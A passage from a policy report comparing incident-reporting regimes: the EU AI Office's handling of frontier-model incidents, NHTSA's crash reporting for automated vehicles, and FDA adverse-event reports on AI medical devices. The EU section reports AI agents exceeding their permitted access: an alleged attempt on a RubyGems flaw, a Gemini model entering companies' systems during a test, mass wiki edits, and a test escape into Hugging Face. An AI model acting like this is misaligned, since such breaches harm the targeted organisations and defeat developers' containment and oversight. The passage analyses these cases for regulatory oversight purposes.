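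The RubyGems case is clearer. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal incident report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI's account is right, there was probably nothing to report, but the researchers' account describes an attempted break-in.

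That same week OpenAI disclosed more cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting. Google had taken nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test run by an outside lab, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment (Fischer and Presta 2026, in *AI Goes Off Script*).

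Fear of fines does not explain this pattern well. OpenAI gave notice of the Hugging Face breach before the Commission had the power to fine anyone, but filed nothing formal on RubyGems after the Commission gained that power. A simpler explanation is that Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so the story was likely to come out anyway. Euractiv suggests another explanation, that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly and reports only the worst events. Three events at one company are too few to show which explanation is right.

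### Why one breach was reportable and the next may not be

In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (the full title ends "If We're Lucky"), Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Article 55 uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines by the effects on people, infrastructure, rights or property. The definition does not include how an AI system behaved or how close it came to causing harm.

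Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face breach even meets the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or was hurt, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and they see neither an infringement of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding, so a company that disagreed could decline to file and make the Commission prove its reading of the law.

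The two articles disagree about July's breach but identify much the same weakness. If an agent escapes a test, enters a company's servers and deletes data that the company cannot recover, the property category plausibly applies. If the agent only reads files and leaves, whether the developer must report the breach depends on guidelines that a court need not follow. Yet a regulator could learn almost as much from the second event about whether the developer can contain its models, because the agent may be the same model with the same faults in both cases.

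The wiki and RubyGems cases are harder still. Editing an open wiki may not breach its security, although a safety regulator would want to know that thousands of agents were coordinating through a public website. At RubyGems, the researchers describe an attempt, which would be a near miss if it failed.

A second dispute is whether the rules cover testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier disagrees, and told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market, including through cyberattacks. Under that condition, a company must also assess the effect on the internal market before filing. The condition also covers damage to the German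 wiki more readily than damage to Hugging Face, an American platform, even though the damage at Hugging Face was much greater.

As in California, the developer makes the first judgment and has most of the evidence. But the EU is in a stronger position in practice, because OpenAI did file on Hugging Face and the Commission can treat its own guidelines as the expected standard even while their legal force is uncertain.

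### The requests for information

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained in May that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally before 2 August. On 29 August the Office issued its first formal requests for information. The legal site Mondaq describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitored models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

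If Mondaq's account is right, the figure of more than 30 refers to the copyright and transparency requests, though press reports often cite it as the response to the summer's incidents. In that case, the number of companies that received safety questions is unknown. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among them (dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026)).

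The safety requests could show that officials had used the filed records or that the records were inadequate, depending on what the Office already had. Much of what it asked for overlaps with the contents of a Model Report. For a company that never signed the Code, such as Meta, a request could produce the first structured account the Office receives. That cannot explain the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed. Lack of contact cannot explain them either, because the Commission had been talking to both companies since July. Yet Virkkunen said in September that the requests had left out some providers because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

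Officials who had read a Model Report closely might still want its main claims repeated in response to an Article 91 request. Such a request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of penalties. A provider that ignores it or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The August requests therefore do not show whether the files were thin, or whether officials had read them carefully or at all.

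The 6 November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence because they dealt specifically with incidents. Virkkunen explained them to journalists in Lisbon, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese outlet ECO. She said that companies always have to report incidents and that the Office had seen those reports, but that it lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

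So officials did look at the reports, at least in these cases, and asked for more information. According to a Commission spokesperson whom Uuk cites at second hand, the Office wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Office could have counted the incidents itself from a complete set of filings, so the first question suggests that some were missing. Article 55 already requires reports to include possible corrective measures, so the last question suggests that the reports had said too little about them, or that practices had changed since.

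It is less clear how far the Office has gone beyond asking questions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta write that the Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But in Lisbon, more than three weeks after the Euronews article, Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations were also possible. The "investigation" is probably an inquiry by written questions, not a formal proceeding. The Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests, and the open letter Uuk summarises urged the Commission to follow them up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

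On 16 November, the Office also presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. It is unclear whether the review drew on companies' filings or on press reports.

### Other ways for information to arrive

Since August, the Office has also had three tools that do not depend on developers reporting themselves, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Staff and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously through a whistleblower inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has broken its obligations. Individuals and organisations can use a general complaints tool, but must identify themselves.

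The general tool excludes complaints about providers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55, which include incident reporting. The researchers who exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents were neither insiders nor, as far as is known, customers building on OpenAI's models, so none of the three tools seems to have suited them. They could have used California's portal. They published their findings, and the Office learned of the incidents at the same time as the public.

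### Who reads the reports

On 31 July the Commission announced that the AI Office would get 38 more people to monitor AI companies (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). By early October the Office employed about 125 people, according to AFP. Benifei said the Office had nowhere near enough staff to match the risks, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said it needed "far more people and technical expertise". Neither the Commission nor its critics have said how many of the 125 handle incident reports.

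The Office also supports innovation and drafts templates, and its supervisory duties are growing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave the Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The same regulation requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on each year's budget.

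A staff shortage could explain why the Office was still working through the August replies in November, but not why it lacked an overall view of the incidents, since officials cannot review reports that companies never sent. More staff would help the Office verify the Model Reports, which already exist.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements for supervision and certification, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

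The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set most of the requirements for them. Articles 73 (incident reporting), 49 (registration) and 71 (the database) are outside those sections, and the regulation did not change their dates. On a literal reading, providers have had to report serious incidents to national authorities since 2 August 2026.

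Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market when those postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring tool sold today could therefore stay outside both the reporting duty and the database for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The reports that national authorities eventually receive will mainly concern newer products, and a lack of reports about an older product will be little evidence that it is safe.

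The regulation also links the two channels more closely. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises will report serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. The Act does not require anyone to review old incident reports before deciding a new case, but an official who has read one can use it to support a request that the Office must answer.

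The guidelines on Article 73 also appear to be still in draft. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The first aim stated in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" in high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the document as a draft in August 2026.

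The delay leaves time to fix a flaw that Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) identified in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, which is that the draft assumes one system causes one event. Their example was pricing software at German fuel stations, where programs reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. A provider there could truthfully say that its own system had not malfunctioned. The 3,103 agents on the German wiki, which fell under the other channel, raised a similar difficulty, because most of the edits may have been harmless individually and the pattern was visible only to people who looked at all of them.

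### The database

The EU database is meant to hold an entry for each high-risk system in the listed uses, and the public will be able to see most of it. It does not appear to be open yet. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reproduces a press report which found that registration had apparently slipped to the second half of 2027. The report noted that the omnibus had not changed the separate article on registration, which could mean that companies still had to register by 2 August 2026. A company that tried to comply would probably have had nowhere to file. If the database is not open, that is enough to explain why nobody consults it, regardless of habit or incentives.

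The omnibus also reduced the information providers must register about a system that falls within a listed use but that they have judged not to be high-risk because it poses no significant risk. They must still register the system and keep their assessment on file for authorities to request. An official who wants to know whether companies are exempting themselves too freely will have to ask each company for its assessments.

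The most sensitive entries will be the hardest to consult. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and market surveillance authorities. Each authority can see only its own country's part. Critical infrastructure systems will appear only in national registers. If a police tool fails in one country, an authority in another can check its own entries to see whether its police use the same product, but it will have to learn of the failure from the Commission, a colleague abroad or the news.

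## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its investigators cite the reports by number when they open an investigation into a possible defect, and anyone can look up those numbers in a public file. Outsiders can therefore trace some reports from the company that filed them to a recall. This is not yet possible for reports to California's Office of Emergency Services or incident reports to the EU AI Office.

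NHTSA had an early-warning system for vehicle defects, but it was poorly suited to automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, manufacturers filed only quarterly, reported a death or injury only if someone had alleged a defect, and did not have to identify vehicles with automated features. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) addressed these gaps with a legal power to demand reports from any person. NHTSA served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded road safety institute, calls the Order the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

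### Who must report, and when

The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies only to the companies it names. In May 2026 it named 106, including carmakers such as Ford and Honda, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and developers of driverless vehicles such as Nuro. Drivers and dealers do not have to report crashes, and neither does a new company until NHTSA adds it to the list.

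The Order uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Levels 3 to 5, which include Waymo's robotaxis, the system does all the driving in some or all conditions. The Order calls these automated driving systems and has stricter rules for them.

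| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or anyone taken to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
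| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The reporting duty covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back just before impact. It also covers a crash in which the vehicle touched nothing but allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly.

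The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which means any information from any source, verified or not, including a news story or data sent by the car. The company does not have to find a likely causal link to its software first, as a provider of a high-risk system in the EU must. The police, a hospital or a tow-truck driver could confirm most of the facts that make a crash reportable under the Order, so it leaves companies much less room to decide that an event does not qualify than California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" does.

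NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, which it updates monthly. Companies can request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the written account of the crash. The written account is often the most useful of the three, so outsiders may have much less information than investigators.

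### The changes of 2025 and the number of reports

In December 2024, Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relayed a Reuters story that the president-elect's transition team had recommended repealing the Order as "excessive". Reuters' sources said Tesla executives also disliked it. NHTSA kept the Order but narrowed it in April 2025.

Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a vulnerable road user, and had to update the report within ten days. NHTSA extended the one-day limit to five days because round-the-clock staffing was costly for companies and its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed.

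The 2025 version also ended the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had no crashes to declare. This saved time, but it removed a way to tell a company with no crashes from one that had not filed.

By August 2025 the file listed more than 2,600 driver-assistance crashes, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis from inside NHTSA, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving systems engaged between July 2021 and June 2025. The number of reports has since grown quickly. In May 2026 NHTSA estimated that it would receive 9,574 reports a year: 3,704 first reports on driver assistance, 5,425 on automated driving, and 445 updates. It had called the driver-assistance figure a high-end estimate, but later said it matched the number of reports arriving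 under the new rules.

These estimates come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the White House's approval of the paperwork. NHTSA had last obtained that approval in March 2023, for three years. It applied for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a company might have been able to resist a penalty for a report missed during any gap. NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, most of them supportive, and left the Order unchanged.

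### Investigations that cite the file

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation publishes a short document whenever it opens a case, and several of these documents list the ID numbers of the crash reports that led to the case.

| Opened | Subject | Reports under the Order cited at opening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Waymo: collisions with gates, chains and parked cars, and possible traffic violations | 18 |
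| 2024 | Zoox, a robotaxi developer: other vehicles running into its cars | 2 |
| October 2024 | Tesla: Full Self-Driving in sun glare and other poor visibility | 4 |
| October 2025 | Tesla: Full Self-Driving running red lights and entering the wrong lane | 11 |
| January 2026 | Waymo: a child struck near a school | 1 |

These five cases cite 36 of the thousands of reports that companies have filed. A low share is normal for a system meant to pick out the few crashes that need a closer look. According to NHTSA, two similar crashes were enough to open the Zoox case. The table does not show how carefully anyone reads the rest of the reports.

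NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) describes a pattern in Waymo's robotaxis that no single report would have revealed. The fleet had only about 444 vehicles, nobody was hurt, and a robotaxi hitting a parking-lot chain is a minor event. But there were seventeen collisions, many of them with objects that a careful driver would have seen, which suggested a common fault. The investigators added five incidents from public sources that did not involve a crash, such as driving towards oncoming traffic.

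The difference between drivers' complaints and reports under the Order is clearer still in the second Tesla case. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, of which 44 came from drivers' complaints. Only three of those involved a crash. The 11 reports under the Order and a few media stories supplied the other 11 crashes and 18 of the 23 injuries. The investigators also noticed that several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and contacted the state police. Tesla has since taken action there. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under the Order.

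Complaints matter because the Order does not cover near misses. In 2025, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm and close to children getting off. The car hit nothing, so the Order required no report, but NHTSA opened an investigation anyway. In 2026, several commenters wanted broader reporting, but NHTSA replied that near-miss reports would add to companies' burden and that it already had complaints and news stories. That answer is reasonable for cars on public streets, where passengers and passers-by can complain, but it would be much weaker for a model running inside a laboratory.

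NHTSA may learn of the most serious crashes by phone before it receives a written report. It said in 2026 that most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash. The crash involving a child near a school may be an example. NHTSA received Waymo's report on 28 January 2026 (NHTSA, 2026) and opened its investigation the same day, according to the federal accident investigator (NTSB, 2026), so it probably already knew about the crash. Written reports still seem necessary, since companies would not phone about a minor crash such as a robotaxi hitting a chain.

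Agencies are asked on the federal paperwork form to state the "actual use" they have made of the information they collect. In its answer, NHTSA explains what the reports are for but does not say how many investigations or recalls came from them. In the accompanying notice, NHTSA said that driver-assistance reports had informed "numerous" investigations, and Engadget put the number of companies involved in such investigations at six by the end of 2024.

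### Cruise's missing facts and Tesla's late reports

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her while it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports under the Order left out the dragging. In a consent order that NHTSA announced on 30 September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to submit a plan for improving its reporting. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence the investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

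The reports existed, but they omitted the fact that mattered most for safety, which was that the car pulled over with a person trapped underneath. A count of filings would have missed this omission. Pulling over with someone trapped underneath is a different defect from failing to avoid her.

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, a type of inquiry, into numerous reports that Tesla had filed "several months or more" after the crashes they described. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla had been required to file most of them within one or five days of receiving notice of the crash. It filed many in a single batch and the rest on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

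The inquiry is also the clearest sign that officials read the crash reports closely. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists no complaints behind it. The evidence was in the reports themselves, and someone had to compare the dates to find it. NHTSA then sent Tesla formal questions on 10 October in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

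In another Tesla case, late reporting may have delayed an investigation by months. A fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that the day after the report, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when its cameras cannot see properly. Less than four months later, NHTSA opened the poor-visibility investigation based on that crash and three others. The document also says that Tesla's limited data labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which investigators believed could have led to under-reporting. In March 2026 they moved the case, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to a more intensive stage called an engineering analysis.

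The Order's reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so a report on a crash the company finds late is not necessarily overdue. But the Order defines notice so broadly that unread data on a company's servers may well count. California's deadline runs from discovery, which is more lenient toward companies that do not look for crashes.

A company that files late, incompletely or untruthfully can owe up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report six months overdue could cost about $5 million, and 28 such reports would reach the maximum. Cruise's civil penalty was about 1% of that maximum. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any penalty for Tesla's late reports.

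### The denominator problem

Anyone can download the file and count each company's crashes, but the counts are almost useless for comparing companies. NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA recorded in 2025 that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, or 104 million a year. Suppose Waymo filed 520 crash reports in a year, and a small competitor drove one million miles and filed 20. Both crash counts are invented for the example.

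| | Reports | Miles driven | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 520 | 104 million | 5 |
| Small competitor | 20 | 1 million | 20 |

On the raw count Waymo looks 26 times worse. Per mile, the competitor has four times as many crashes.

Mileage data alone would not make crash rates reliable, because the crash counts are unreliable too. Many cars with Level 2 systems cannot send crash data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. If two carmakers each had 50 reportable crashes in 100 million miles of assisted driving, one that received data from its cars might learn of 45, while one that relied on complaints might learn of 10. Their reported rates would be 0.45 and 0.10 crashes per million miles, so the carmaker relying on complaints would look safer even though both companies' cars crashed equally often.

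Tesla accounted for 2,308 of the driver-assistance crashes that heise online counted, nearly 90%, and for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the Reuters figures from 2024. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more real-time data from them. Both factors would raise Tesla's count even if its software were no more dangerous than other companies', but they don't show that its software is as safe. Driving conditions also affect the comparison, since the risk per mile differs between motorways and cities. NHTSA warns about all of these limits on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where the public downloads the data.

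When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage, it refused. It described the Order as an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This reasoning is mostly right for finding defects, because Waymo's collisions with gates and chains pointed to a fault regardless of how far the fleet had driven. It is less convincing for noticing that a system is getting worse, since that also requires a crash rate, and the companies already have the mileage data.

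### The carmakers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, argues that crash data without mileage cannot support valid comparisons or sound policy. It recommended ending Level 2 reporting, shortening the 30-second window to five seconds, exempting minor damage, and allowing five business days to file instead of five calendar days, but it did not recommend adding mileage.

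The Alliance's main complaint is the burden of reporting. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, or about $2.4 million a year across the industry. The Alliance replies that this counts only the reports that companies file. To find those crashes, a manufacturer must check every crash it hears of, and some early accounts are too vague to classify. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under the older early-warning rules. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the number of crashes to check will keep growing.

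The Alliance is probably right that NHTSA's estimate leaves out much of the work. Its proposal to drop Level 2 is harder to defend, because two of the five investigations in the table above concern a Level 2 product. NHTSA also defended Level 2 reporting more generally, saying it needs 30 seconds to capture confusion over whether the car or the driver was in control. NHTSA did not directly answer the Alliance's remaining argument, that nobody has weighed the burden against the safety benefit. It could have done so by counting the investigations and recalls that began with the reports.

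NHTSA had already conceded the complaint about duplicates. Under the earlier versions, a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet operator might each have had to report the same crash. NHTSA found that the extra reports had little value and sometimes confused its staff, who could not always tell that a report described a crash already on file. Since June 2025, one report has been enough unless another company has materially different information. This change, the end of the empty monthly reports and other cuts lowered NHTSA's estimate of the annual workload from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

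### One agency from form to recall

It is unusual for one agency to write the form, hold the records, question the companies and have the power to order recalls. An official who notices that a report is missing information can demand it from the company. Cal OES, by contrast, receives reports under a law that gives it no power to order a developer to fix anything.

In the first Waymo case, Waymo filed its reports, NHTSA found the pattern in them, and Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over software that failed to detect barriers such as chains and gates. It had recalled 672 vehicles the year before, after a robotaxi hit a utility pole in Arizona. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes both recalls as responses to the investigation. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025), a Reuters article,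 reports that NHTSA closed the case after 14 months without further action, citing the recalls. Waymo might have fixed the fault anyway, since it had its own records of every collision, but it knew that NHTSA was asking about the gates and could order a recall.

NHTSA has another advantage over a regulator of frontier models, because crashes on public roads leave wreckage, injured people and police records. It checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies have not reported.

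The same concentration of power gives companies a reason to be less than candid, as Cruise was. Airline staff report to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them, whereas a robotaxi company reports to the agency that can take its cars off the road. NHTSA relies on compulsory reporting and on facts that others can check, which works better for crashes than it would for near misses that only the company has seen. Because NHTSA issued the Order itself, a new administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which would be harder to repeal and would give carmakers the formal consultation they say the Order should have had.

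## AI medical devices in the US adverse-event database

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much the same powers over medical devices in the United States as NHTSA has over cars, from writing the reporting form to ordering recalls. Its reporting rules date from 1995 and grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. That system now also covers AI products. According to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), the FDA has authorised almost 1,400 of them, and manufacturers validated nearly all of them only on accuracy or similar measures, not on whether patients did better. Evidence of harm to patients therefore has to come mostly from reports after sale.

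### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The malfunction rule covers near misses, which California's SB 53 and NHTSA's Order mostly leave out. The manufacturer has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

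Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers file more than 95% of reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

The manufacturer classifies each event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, chooses codes for what went wrong, and describes the event in its own words. FDA analysts can use the codes to look for clusters and then read the descriptions. In 2022, for example, officials evaluated reports that a silicone breathing tube was failing to ventilate patients, and they warned health care providers by letter. The manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice two days later, and in September the FDA gave the recall its most serious classification.

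That case comes from *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. FDA officials told the auditors that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year. Few of these can get the attention that the breathing tube did. The FDA routinely reviews every report marked as a death, but whether anyone opens one of the others probably depends largely on how the manufacturer coded it.

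### 943 reports in fourteen years

Babic and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports across 823 devices, about as many reports as the FDA receives for all devices in two to four hours. Most AI devices have no reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found MAUDE reports for only 52 of the 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar share, 5.2%, and a higher one for other devices cleared through the same route. AI devices may harm fewer people, since many only help doctors read scans, or their errors may be harder to notice.

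Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patient samples drew 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor drew 275, mostly for wrong readings. Babic and colleagues caution that the two products may not be worse than others, because nobody knows how often people use each device and the two companies may just file more diligently. They also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of AI reports, compared with about 85% for other devices. That does not fit their table, in which the four product types with the most reports account for 82%.

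Many reports lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in all device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the researchers' listed counts add up to 610 of 943 reports, or 65%. The public versions of the reports are redacted, so FDA staff may have details that the researchers could not see, but redaction would not obviously explain why AI devices fare worse. Part of the explanation may be that many of the reports concern a home glucose monitor. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the customer had refused to troubleshoot, and in another that nobody had answered its follow-up messages.

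Where manufacturers did fill in the fields, they sometimes chose the wrong category. They filed only two reports as deaths, both about the Dario monitor, and neither caller suggested that the monitor was involved. HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans, filed an injury report in 2019 after a patient with a negative result needed an urgent heart procedure. Its investigation blamed a human analyst, not the software. The WAVE platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions. In both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it recurred. An official who read the death reports first would see the Dario cases before the much more dangerous WAVE failures.

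### A form for faults that happen one at a time

A single report can describe a cracked hip implant, but an AI device can fail without any one result looking like a fault. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily failed, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Discovering this requires comparing many predictions with the eventual diagnoses, and the adverse-event form covers only one event at a time.

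A drop in accuracy is hidden in the same way. Suppose software for reading scans misses 5 tumours in every 100 when a hospital buys it, and 15 in every 100 after the hospital changes its scanners. A doctor who discovers one missed tumour cannot tell whether it is one of the five expected misses or one of the ten extra. Even if the manufacturer files an accurate report on that patient, an FDA analyst who reads it will not learn that the error rate has tripled.

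Babic and colleagues describe two ways an AI device can perform poorly while working as its maker built it, which leaves no malfunction to report. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, for instance when a hospital uses a tool in a region with different common diseases. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a company trains a glucose monitor on obese younger men and then sells it to thinner older men. A third problem is instability, in which two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get different results. A skin cancer tool might do this if it responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. Finding instability requires comparing at least two patients.

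The FDA's list of problem codes covers some AI errors. A wrong AI result fits under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which manufacturers used 156,996 times between April and August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. Only the code for implants that fail to bond with bone was used more often. But the code describes a single bad result, regardless of the device's usual error rate, and most of the other common codes are for physical faults such as breaks, leaks and flat batteries. In 15,295 cases the filer chose a code meaning that no suitable code was available, though the data do not show how many of those involved AI.

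Some problems never become reports. If emergency doctors find an AI triage tool useless, they will probably ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer will have any duty to tell the FDA.

### Late reports and grouped reports

Reports on AI devices also share the faults of the wider system. Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers filed on all kinds of device between September 2019 and December 2022. Schneider reports that 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% in 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% later than that. The other 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million reports as missing the deadline, but that figure appears to include the reports without valid dates, and about 600,000 were certainly late.

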